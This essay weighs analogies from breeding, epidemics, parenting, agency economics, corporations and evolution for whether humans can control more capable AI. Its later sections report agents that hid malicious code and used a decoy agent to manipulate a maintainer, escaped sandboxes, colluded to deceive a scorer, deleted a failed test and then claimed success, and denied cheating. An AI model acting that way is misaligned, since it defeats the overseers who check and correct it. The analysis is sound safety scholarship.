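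The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that natural selection can work on software but denies that it makes today's AI selfish. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he repeats an argument from his paper with Simon Friederich that what matters is who controls reproduction. Dairy cows also meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and they are docile because farmers choose which ones breed. Companies, customers and regulators likewise favour AI that is helpful and obedient. Selection can involve many breeders with different tastes without being blind, as it did with dogs. Boudry sees serious danger only in AI that goes *feral*, meaning that it reproduces in the wild without any human choosing which copies survive.

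Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry replied that the comparison with domestication is falsely reassuring. Breeders select farm animals for traits like milk and fur, which have little bearing on whether people can control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which closes the gap in ability that lets humans stay in control. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This is a good reply to the claim that ability automatically brings a wish to dominate, but it does little to answer Müller and colleagues, who worry about what people could do if something went wrong. However well a chess program plays, it has no abilities that would help it resist being switched off.

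Domestication also works only on traits that breeders can observe. Boudry argues that deception lowers an AI's fitness because laboratories retrain models that deceive. But they can retrain only against deception they notice, so a model that deceives undetected would pass. In a case from Christiano's Toronto lecture, Field reports, a Claude agent being tested by the UK AI Security Institute posted malicious code on GitHub. The agent had been trained to be helpful, but when a human maintainer blocked it, it hid what it had done and tried to steer the maintainer by creating a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and argue that the request was reasonable.

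Boudry attributes apparent deception in language models to their skill at continuing a story, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say. That may explain some of the behaviour, but it does little to help the people an agent deceives, who in this case were real, as Egan notes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed in July and August 2026 that their AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems. None of these agents was feral in Boudry's sense, which requires reproducing without human choice and not just escaping. But these cases suggest that selection by people has so far produced AI that is less tame than Boudry's argument implies.

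If an AI did go feral, attempts to get rid of it could make matters worse, because any measure short of complete eradication selects for whatever survives it. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics. Suppose ten bacteria in a population of a million are resistant to a drug that kills 99.9 per cent of the rest. After one dose, about 1,000 ordinary bacteria and all ten resistant ones survive, which raises the resistant share from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. After a second dose, roughly one ordinary bacterium and the ten resistant ones are left.

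Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to eradicate, but expects an arms race with no permanent winner, as with computer viruses. Defenders would use tame AIs to hunt the feral ones. Boudry also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The best-measured case of a pathogen and host adapting to each other supports that claim, though it is less reassuring than it sounds.

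### Rabbits and smallpox

In 1950 Australian scientists released myxoma virus to kill European rabbits, which had overrun the country. The virus causes only mild disease in its natural hosts in South America, but the released strain killed more than 99 per cent of the European rabbits it infected. Australia's rabbit population fell from about 600 million to about 100 million in two years.

The virologist Frank Fenner and colleagues then collected samples of the virus from the field and tested them on laboratory rabbits whose ancestors had never been exposed to the disease, so that any change in death rates had to come from the virus. Between 1955 and 1958, fewer than 1 per cent of samples were as lethal as the original strain. More than half belonged to a grade that killed between 70 and 95 per cent of infected rabbits.

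Mosquitoes explain most of this. They carry the virus from the skin of one rabbit to another, so the number of new infections from each sick rabbit is roughly:

new infections = infections per day × days infectious

The original strain usually killed a rabbit in less than two weeks. A somewhat milder strain left the rabbit alive and infectious for longer, so it spread further. Very mild strains also spread poorly, because they left less virus in the skin for mosquitoes to pick up.

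The rabbits also became more resistant. Fenner's group infected young wild rabbits from one district with the same strain of virus year after year. The strain killed about 90 per cent of rabbits from a population with no history of the disease, but about 26 per cent of those from the district after seven epidemics. The virus later became more dangerous again, and some samples from the 1990s caused the immune systems of laboratory rabbits to collapse. By then Australia had perhaps 200 to 300 million wild rabbits.

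Boudry is right that the host survived, but about five-sixths of the population disappeared first. The rabbits recovered because susceptible ones died young and resistant ones bred within months, so resistance spread. People could hardly recover this way, because seven human generations would take most of two centuries.

The myxoma virus became milder only because it needed living rabbits to spread. A second rabbit virus, which causes haemorrhagic disease, escaped in 1995 from quarantined trials on an island off South Australia. It has remained highly lethal, and one suggested reason is that flies can carry it from carcasses. Feral AI would have a similar reason to spare people while it needed them to run power stations and make chips, but not if robots could do that work.

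The comparison should also include the people who released myxoma. They chose a highly lethal strain, but within a few years a less lethal one had replaced it because selection in the field favored spread over lethality. They could not withdraw the virus or restore its original strength. The release greatly harmed the rabbits, as they intended, but did not give them control of the virus.

Humans, by contrast, eradicated smallpox, which is also caused by a poxvirus. The disease killed about 30 per cent of those who caught it, and there were still some 10 to 15 million cases a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967. Health workers looked for outbreaks, isolated the sick and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977. Humans could work out how smallpox spread and stop it, whereas rabbits could only become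 resistant through natural selection. The more intelligent party won in this case, so it does not support arguments that compare humans to the pathogen.

Smallpox eradication also qualifies the argument about antibiotics. Vaccination never reached everyone, so variants that could evade it would have had an advantage, but none took over before the campaign was finished. An imperfect measure favours variants that can escape it, but doesn't guarantee that one will arise in time, especially if escape needs several changes at once.

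Whether people could repeat this success against feral AI depends on whether it shares the features that made smallpox unusually easy to eradicate. Smallpox had no animal hosts, its rash made cases easy to spot, and one vaccine gave lasting protection. A copy of an AI on somebody's server has no such visible sign, and anyone with a stored copy can start it again. Even smallpox caused one more death after its last natural case, when the virus infected a woman at a medical school in Birmingham, England, in 1978. Boudry notes that smallpox is still the only infectious disease that people have eradicated after centuries of effort, though this is true only of human diseases, since cattle plague has also been eradicated.

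### Does the mother obey the baby?

Pathogens provide many examples of harm and influence, a few of steering and none of control. A baby seems a more promising example of control because its mother does what it seems to want. But her getting up when it cries at night doesn't show that it controls her, since she would do so whether she was obeying the baby or merely cared about it. When the baby's demands conflict with its interests, she acts on its interests. She holds it still for a vaccination even though it screams, and she takes a knife away when it reaches for one.

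Lazarus reports an example from Hinton that comes closer to control. A baby in a highchair drops its spoon, its mother picks it up, and the baby looks at her and drops it again. Hinton reads this as the baby trying to get control of its mother. The baby does steer her, because she does the specific thing it wants, but it can't make her continue once she is no longer willing to play.

Biology gives a more general reason to expect the mother to prevail. In 1974 Robert Trivers worked out when the interests of parents and offspring diverge. Suppose that more milk benefits this baby by B and harms the mother's future children by C. The mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours her stopping once C is greater than B. The baby is twice as closely related to itself as to a full brother or sister, so selection favours the baby demanding milk until C is greater than 2B. When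 C is between B and 2B, selection therefore favours the baby demanding milk and the mother refusing it. Babies protest at this stage, but their mothers still wean them.

The baby's power is therefore mostly an ability to inform someone who already wants to help. People who had this power over a superintelligent AI might live very well, but they could not use it to overrule the AI when it was mistaken about what was good for them. Hinton largely accepts this. In a slide that BetaKit quotes, he hopes that AI mothers will want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential", and he told TMTPost that technology leaders would dislike the idea because they would no longer be the boss.

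The mother and baby therefore add little to Hinton's count of zero as evidence about control. They are better evidence about goals, because they show that a more capable party can care enough about a less capable one to tolerate a great deal from it. The comparison is imperfect even for goals. Hinton conceded to Lazarus that a mother and baby are closer in intelligence than people and future AI will be. Babies also don't build their mothers, whereas under Hinton's proposal humans would have to build AI that cares about them and then depend on it. Maternal care in mammals has been evolving for some 200 million years, and some mothers still abandon their young.

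## Institutions that direct experts

Institutions direct experts who know more than they do. They rarely rely on affection, yet the experts mostly do the job. Patients cannot tell whether a surgeon has made a good incision, and most voters could not run a power grid. A company's directors meet a few times a year to supervise executives who work there all week. Judges decide patent cases about chemistry they have not studied since school.

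Institutions that direct experts look like the kind of example Hinton asked Kantrowitz for. In April 1951, during the Korean War, President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who knew far more about warfare than Truman did. Three years later, American officials revoked the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The US government has since disowned the Oppenheimer decision, but the officials did not need to understand the physics to cut off his access to secret work.

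These principals control experts without following their reasoning. A patient asks for a second opinion, a board hires auditors, and a judge hears opposing experts who each have good reason to expose the other's mistakes. All of them also rely on licensing bodies, courts and the police. The people who check a surgeon's work include other surgeons, so the gap in expertise that a hospital has to manage is much smaller than the gap between surgeon and patient. The surgeon's advantage over the patient is also limited to surgery. The comparison therefore reassures us about AI only if somebody able to check its work will exist and will be on people's side.

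### Hanson's twelve-year-old monarch

The economist Robin Hanson argued from this reference class in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The post replies to Christiano, who had described a slow loss of control in which AI gets very good at achieving whatever people can easily measure. For example, companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints instead of crime. Systems that seek influence for its own sake then spread, until humans could not recover if many of them failed together.

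Hanson treats this as a claim about agents in the economist's sense. When a principal can't see everything an agent knows and does, the agent may earn an *agency rent*, which is pay beyond the minimum needed to hire it. The principal may also get less of what it wants. Hanson expects both losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so if AI doubled what people got done, they might lose twice as much to agency problems and still be about twice as well off. Christiano's fear, as Hanson reads it, requires the losses to outgrow the gains so much that people end up far worse off than before.

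Hanson lists many conditions under which economists have found agents harder to manage. These include when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisy, when either side is impatient or dislikes risk, when few others could do the job, and when agents can easily coordinate. But economists have not found that "smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and the rents still tend to be modest. Hanson asks the reader to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable ministers, and suspects the child would do better. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different has the burden of arguing for it.

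Even if Hanson is right about intelligence, several items on his list describe AI agents fairly well. A handful of companies make the strongest models, so customers have few alternatives. On hidden information, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons why a supervisor cannot fully see what an AI agent is doing. The agent works from text the supervisor hasn't read, its reasoning is hard to work out from the numbers inside the model, and its explanation may leave things out.

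Copies of one model can also coordinate on a scale that human employees would struggle to match. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran on agents in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in the test also escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

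### Paying for effort that nobody can see

A standard model of hidden effort shows where rents come from. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold miner whose employer can see how much gold comes up but not how hard the miner digs. Suppose that digging hard costs the miner c and raises the chance of finding gold from q to p. The employer pays a bonus b if the miner finds gold and nothing otherwise, and cannot fine the miner for finding none.

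The miner can expect pb − c from digging hard and qb from shirking. Digging hard is worthwhile only if pb − c is at least qb, which means that

b ≥ c/(p − q)

At the smallest bonus that works, the miner's expected pay is pc/(p − q). Subtracting the cost of the effort gives the rent:

rent = pc/(p − q) − c = cq/(p − q)

This equals qb, the amount a shirker could expect to collect by luck. The employer has to pay the miner at least that much, or the miner would do better to shirk and hope for luck.

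Let c be 10 and p be 0.8. If a shirking miner finds gold 40 per cent of the time, so that q is 0.4, the bonus must be 25 and the rent is 10. If q is 0.7, the bonus must be 100 and the rent is 70. The miner does the same work in both cases, but in the second a find is much weaker evidence of that work. The employer might then reasonably give up on paying for effort. Paying for hard digging is better than paying nothing and relying on luck only if a find is worth at least 50 in the first case and at least 800 in the second.

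Intelligence could affect every term in the formula, though it isn't a term itself. A more capable miner may find the work easier, which lowers c, or do it better, which raises p. If c is 5, p is 0.9 and q stays at 0.4, the rent falls from 10 to 4, as Hanson would expect. But ability may also help a miner produce something that passes for success without doing the work, which raises q. If q also rises to 0.8, the rent is 40. The model therefore supports neither side until we know whether ability helps an agent more with doing the work or with faking success.

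The rent also depends on the ban on fines. If q is 0.4 and the employer can pay 15 for a find and charge the miner 10 for a failure, the miner will still dig hard but earn no rent. It is unclear what would count as a fine for an AI. A developer has more power over a model than an employer has over a miner, since it can retrain or delete the model, but the threat of this is a deterrent only if it affects the model's behaviour.

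### Actions the principal never thought of

The miner in this model can only dig hard or shirk, and the employer knows that these are the options. Real miners have other options, such as salting the mine, which means planting gold in it. In 1997, investors in the Canadian company Bre-X learned that somebody had salted the samples from its site in Indonesia. The stock market had valued the company at about six billion Canadian dollars.

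Suppose that salting costs the miner s and earns the bonus for certain. It pays better than honest digging whenever

s < (1 − p)b + c

The miner gains by salting if it costs less than 15 when the bonus is 25, or less than 30 when the bonus is 100. An employer who has never heard of salting therefore creates the most temptation to salt when effort is hardest to see, because that case needs the largest bonus. Salting can also cost the employer much more than shirking, since the employer may spend a fortune on a worthless mine rather than just lose some gold.

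Telling an agent what not to do helps only partly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 AI models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. When the instructions listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. However, four models cheated more when told not to, and eight still passed some tasks by cheating. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the computers that ran the test.

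Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined how much economists' models of agency can tell us about AI, and consulted several economists who specialise in contracts. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Economists usually give both sides the same limits on their rationality or make the principal the more capable one, as when a firm exploits its customers' mistakes. Hanson's statement that economists have not found smarter agents more troublesome is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because hardly any economists had studied principals who are less rational than their agents.

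Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in the models' assumptions can produce very different results. For example, the miner's rent rose sevenfold when q went from 0.4 to 0.7. Nearly all the models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson think this is reasonable while AIs are about as smart as people, or if other powerful AIs do the enforcing. They add that people who could not enforce contracts with AIs would soon stop using them. That seems right for an agent whose bad behaviour shows early and does limited damage, but if an agent behaves well until it has a lot of power, people have no reason to stop using it before then.

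Almost all of these models leave out the problem the salted mine illustrates, that the principal may not know every action open to the agent. For AI accidents, this is the most important omission, because people who worry about them expect developers to overlook a catastrophic action. A few economists have modelled principals who don't know every action. In one of their models, an employer doesn't know that a worker can improve short-run results in a way that hurts the employer later, and the employer ends up worse off. Carlier and Davidson doubt that such models teach much, because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. People disagree about whether AI developers will overlook something terrible, and a model that assumes the answer can't resolve that disagreement.

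Hanson answered in the comments that real principals constantly fail to foresee things, and that economists built their models to explain real principals. If the models had failed badly because they left out unforeseen actions, someone would have had good reason to add them. So he argued that either AI will surprise people in a very different way or on a very different scale, or better models of surprise would be a useful contribution, which the people who want them should make. To the complaint that the conclusions would be too obvious, he replied that supply and demand is also obvious and still useful.

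Hanson is right that people already live with agents who surprise them. Bre-X's investors did not know the samples had been salted, but they lost only what they had invested, and the fraud ended soon after outsiders drilled their own holes beside the old ones. Nobody at Bre-X could stop the drilling. Principals usually survive surprises from human agents for reasons like these, which lie outside the contract between them.

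Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. AIs could earn ordinary ones, accumulate influence, and only later use it against people. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who buys a gun with her wages and later shoots her employer. An economist measuring agency rents would see nothing wrong with the wages. This defends Christiano against Hanson's objection, but it also means he can't cite research on agency to support his scenario. Hanson and Christiano agree that most of the wealth AIs produce could go to their owners, in which case the AIs themselves would get rich through rents.

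### Rulers who lost their thrones

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, discussed the example of the child monarch in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Edward V of England was twelve, the age in Hanson's example, when his "protector" Richard deposed him in 1483, took the throne as Richard III and then probably had him killed. Athittayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Armstrong adds that advisers have also deposed many adult rulers.

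These cases are counterexamples to the suggestion that agency failures are always modest, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence. Richard had soldiers and custody of the boy, and a less intelligent duke with the same advantages might also have taken the throne. The Guangxu Emperor was 27 when Cixi confined him, and he was hardly her principal, since she had put him on the throne when he was three. Edward did not choose Richard from several candidates, so his case is not direct evidence on Hanson's question of whether a child should choose the more capable minister.

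Armstrong also chose the cases by how they ended. Henry III became king of England at nine and reigned for 56 years. His regent, William Marshal, was one of the most formidable soldiers in Europe. Louis XIV inherited the French throne at four and kept it until he died. A commenter objected to the selection and suggested a fairer test, checking whether child rulers lose power more often than adult ones.

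These objections don't undermine Armstrong's main conclusion, because it is about institutions. He argues that Hanson, by looking at economics and not politics, limited the evidence to places where courts and rivals punish agents who go too far. Agents betray their principals completely "when they can get away with it". Whether future institutions could catch and punish a powerful AI is a separate question, and Armstrong thinks people can't count on it. One reader added that the institutions that now restrain human agents took a long time to develop, and that there may be less time to develop them for AI.

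Political scientists have studied what happens when the agent can seize the principal's job. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model, which he built with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, of a ruler deciding whether to recruit a right-hand man who may later attempt a coup. A very able agent gets more done but is harder to keep loyal, so rulers generally choose someone moderately competent. Gehlbach's example is Stalin's reliance on Vyacheslav Molotov, who was less able than Trotsky. A ruler who would probably lose a struggle for power does best with no right-hand man. Idi Amin, for example, often served as his own defence minister. Kemal Atatürk could risk having the very capable İsmet İnönü as his right-hand man because Atatürk was so capable himself.

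Gehlbach's examples illustrate the model and do not test it. But the model contradicts Hanson on exactly the point in dispute, because here a smarter agent is more trouble, and more so the less able the principal is. It also suggests that people facing a large capability gap should sometimes choose a weaker AI than they could get. (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin had modelled the trade-off between loyalty and competence years earlier.)

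Economists who assume that contracts hold have found something similar. In *Wall Street Occupations*, Axelson and Bond (2015) model finance jobs in which effort is hard to monitor and a careless employee can lose a great deal of money. They find that the most talented people may be unable to get these jobs because they are "too hard to manage". One possible reason is that talented people have good alternatives, so they worry less about being dismissed. Hanson's statement about the literature was therefore too strong. His larger point is less affected, because the employers in the model respond by hiring someone else, which is a loss but far from a catastrophe.

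### Companies as more capable agents

Companies are perhaps the best example of agents that outperform any individual who oversees them. Boeing can design and build an airliner, which no single person could do. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) takes the standard argument that advanced AI will probably be disastrous and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Companies pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they have far greater abilities than an individual. If the argument were sound, Grace says, it should show that companies will probably destroy the world. Companies cause real problems, but people don't usually consider those problems existential.

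Grace anticipates the obvious replies that companies consist of humans who can rein them in, and that companies may not be clever or coherent enough to be that dangerous. Grace fairly responds that the argument about AI must then mention these features and show that AI lacks them. The reply about humans matters most, as Volkswagen's case shows.

From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. A small team at West Virginia University drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment and measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit. The team had far fewer engineers than Volkswagen, but measuring exhaust is much easier than building a clean diesel engine. Once regulators pursued the case, an engineer who had worked on the software pleaded guilty and helped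 the prosecutors. A company staffed entirely by AIs, like those Patel imagines, might have no employee who would help prosecutors in this way.

Even when control of a company succeeds, it protects only the people who exercise it. Parliament kept control of the East India Company and took over its territories in 1858, but this did little to protect the Indians the company had conquered and taxed.

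Grace also doubts that intelligence brings much power within a society. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". Power depends heavily on money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for being trustworthy. People may decline to give these to AI, but they may also hand them over for convenience. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but sees no good case that it is overwhelmingly likely.

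### Control without matching the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for relying on institutions in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more than intelligence. They accept that AI's capabilities may grow indefinitely, but argue that people can stop those capabilities from turning into power.

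Their methods mostly come from ordinary engineering. Auditors examine a system before and during use, and monitors call in a human when it behaves unexpectedly. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set limit. Under the rule of "least privilege", from computer security, a system gets only the access its task requires. Designers can make its actions reversible and can use simpler, more reliable AIs to watch more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a human to approve every decision, because the human would either approve decisions without properly checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor.

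This describes how institutions control experts better than the picture of a patient watching a surgeon does. But Narayanan and Kapoor attach a condition, writing that control is much more tractable if AI will not be meaningfully more capable than humans assisted by AI. They expect few real tasks to be like chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing to the machine. Someone who expects a large gap even between AI and AI-assisted humans disagrees with that forecast, and a list of safety techniques won't settle the disagreement. Least privilege, for instance, works only while the system can't break out of its limits, and OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs in July.

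Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much to make AI companies careful, and regulation to cover what markets miss. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has the strongest safety record and leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a very powerful company might do enormous damage before its carelessness put it out of business. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and say they do not know what will follow the advanced AI they describe.

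### Overseers of AI at work

OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of an institution rejecting a very capable system, presumably at some loss to itself. But the model failed the company's own standards, as Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, and the company also ran the tests and judged the results. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about a model that fails such tests than about one that passes when it should have failed.

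OpenAI said that month that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026).

Public bodies and independent firms now test AI as well. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. The institute caught them anyway, so oversight does not always depend on the agent's honesty.

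Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, allows a comparison between models. Its test of cheating covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, according to Faisal, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. These are some of the results:

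| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating clearly does not simply increase with capability. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models on sale and cheated least, and Google's and Anthropic's newer models cheated less than the older ones in the table. A comment under Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias describes a loosely similar result from Phelps and Ranson in 2023. In their study, shopping agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their customers' wishes, but the more capable GPT-4 responded less flexibly to changes in what the customer could see.

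This gives Hanson some support because it counts against the idea that smarter agents must be worse agents. It doesn't test his claim directly, because his claim holds everything else equal and these developers differ in much more than the ability of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic may, for example, train harder against cheating. The results give less support to the hope that markets will eliminate poorly controlled AI, because companies released models that cheated in more than half of runs.

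The sample is also small. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, but the 25 scenarios come from only 11 environments, and repeating a scenario gives little evidence of how a model would behave in a different one. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The sample is even less useful for detecting rare disasters. A model that did something catastrophic in one situation in nine would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 25 independent scenarios without doing so.

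A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much harm each cheat does, which is what Hanson and Christiano disagree about. GPT-6.2 Astra would do more damage per run than Gemini 3.8 Flash if each of its cheats did about 80 times as much harm. And Gray Swan can count only the cheating it recognises, in scenarios its own researchers wrote and understand. A more capable agent might cheat less, or it might cheat in ways the researchers miss.

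Evidence from ordinary use slightly eases the concern that tests are artificial. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examines 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents, drawn from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own use of such agents. Agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent of sessions and seriously misreported their success in about 2 per cent. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said that it had converted the tests. Zhang's team could see this because the agent mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning. Boards of directors have no such record of a chief executive's thoughts, and overseers of AI will keep this advantage only while agents go on writing down what they are doing.

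## Evolution and the humans it produced

Every model in Gray Swan's table cheated at least occasionally, though presumably none of the companies in it wanted agents that cheat. This doesn't surprise people who expect AI to be misaligned. They argue that training rewards what a mind does without determining what it wants, and their favourite precedent is natural selection and the humans it produced.

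Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. The usual measure is *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly the number of copies of an individual's genes that reach later generations, including copies that relatives pass on. The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when helping a relative increases it. A gene that makes its carrier help will spread if

r × B > C

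Here B is the number of extra children the relative has because of the help, C is the number the helper gives up, and r is how closely the two are related, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Giving up one child so that a sister can have three more increases the helper's fitness, because half of three is more than one. Doing the same for a cousin reduces it.

Hardly anyone makes decisions to maximize their reproductive fitness. People want sweet food, sex, friends and safe children, and for most of human history those who wanted these things left more descendants. Then people invented sucralose, which is about 600 times as sweet as sugar but provides almost no energy, and contraception, which lets them have sex without having children. Men who wanted fitness for its own sake would pay to donate sperm, but in many countries sperm banks pay their donors.

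Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply this to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its fourth chapter, which has online *Resources for Chapter 4* to go with it, is called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Developers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They use *gradient descent*, a method that repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, each time in the direction that slightly improves its score in training. The argument goes like this:

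1. Natural selection favoured fitness, but the minds it produced wanted other things, which happened to lead to fitness where those minds evolved.
2. Once those minds had more options, they pursued what they wanted at the expense of fitness.
3. Gradient descent likewise favours whatever scores well in training.
4. So an AI may come to want things that merely led to good scores, and pursue them at people's expense once it has more options.

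*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir, explains why people keep making this comparison. Doomimir says that human evolution is "our only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence". That is a good reason to study it closely, but it also means that the reference class has only one member and can't supply a base rate.

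### Could anyone have predicted ice cream?

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as holding that hardly anyone could have foreseen that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or contraceptive sex. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's post, replies that all three were predictable because each triggers a mechanism that evolved to detect progress towards a useful subgoal. For example, a sweet taste used to indicate energy, so a clever observer might have guessed that people would eventually find a way to get the taste without the energy.

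Lieder seems right about the general pattern, and Yudkowsky and Soares about the details. Nobody could have predicted sucralose specifically, and chemists discovered its sweetness by accident in 1976. The general pattern is still useful to developers, who can list the signals that stand in for what people want and ask how an AI might produce each signal alone. When companies train chatbots, users' approval often stands in for helpfulness, and flattery wins approval without helping. Yudkowsky and Soares cite ChatGPT, which became extremely sycophantic after an update in 2025, as support for their view. Someone who had thought about sweeteners might have predicted this problem, but OpenAI still released the update and withdrew it within days.

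### What developers can do that evolution could not

The philosopher Will MacAskill, reviewing the book, called evolution a fine analogy for giving a layperson the gist of AI training but a bad one for judging how hard alignment is. He thinks the most basic difference is that evolution was not trying to produce beings that would maximise fitness in new environments, whereas AI developers are trying to do the equivalent. He still worries about AI, and puts the chance of a takeover at between 1 and 10 per cent.

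MacAskill adds that developers can do several things that evolution could not. They can observe an AI in a very wide range of situations, including ones chosen to trip it up. They can shape an individual mind in detail throughout training, whereas natural selection can only act on the minds that randomly varied genomes produce. They can use interpretability tools to see partly what is happening inside a model. They can also train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection strongly rewarded.

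The point about shaping minds in detail is probably the most important, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) develop it furthest in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and wrote the essay because critics kept telling them that their work would destroy the world. They point out that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. The human genome would fit into about 750 megabytes, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every number in the network that produces the behaviour. Evolution is therefore like someone who designs a learning method but never adjusts the mind that results. Such a designer could easily fail to predict the mind's quirks, but that would be little evidence about how well developers can predict a network they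 train directly.

Barnett and colleagues think the way people learn during their lives is a better comparison. They write that someone who grows up in a culture that universally regards lending at interest as immoral will reliably come to regard it as immoral too. This is a reasonable example of training that works, although the historical results were more mixed. Medieval merchants who had grown up with the Church's ban learned to appear to comply by hiding interest in the exchange rates of their bills. Children also start with social instincts that an AI might not have.

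Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, had raised a related objection in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so selection could not penalise a craving for it, whereas developers can penalise an AI for things they don't want. AI systems are also exposed directly to human values in training, while early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them aim at it. The difference is real, but it is possible to understand a goal without having it. Biologists, for example, know exactly what inclusive fitness is and still use contraception.

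If developers choose what to reward and watch the results, they resemble animal breeders more than natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes this comparison, and Christiano has argued for it too. Boudry makes a similar comparison to dairy cows in the debate about selection among AI systems. Christiano imagines people breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction. He expects the resulting humans would be friendly and correctable across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully at every stage, he thinks it would plausibly break down only very far beyond current human abilities.

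One reader of this debate answered that the breeding comparison leaves out a late change in human circumstances. Humans started with few options and later became able to remake their surroundings, which gave them better ways to satisfy the same desires. An AI that goes from chatbot to potential ruler would go through the same kind of change, and nobody can test for it properly. Developers could hand over power gradually, like a king who gives a rebellious general one battalion at a time, but the general can wait for the last battalion before rebelling. Or they could trick the AI into thinking it could take over, which the reader compares to asking a person what they would do as god-emperor of the galaxy, an offer the person would never believe.

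The objection works against anyone who treats breeding as proof of safety, but Christiano doesn't, since he expects a breakdown eventually. It is weaker against using breeding to estimate how difficult control is. Breeders who know that their animals will one day have more options can select for how they behave as their options increase, much as employers promote an employee in stages. But breeders can't rule out that an animal is clever enough to realize the stages are a test.

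### How much of the case rests on evolution

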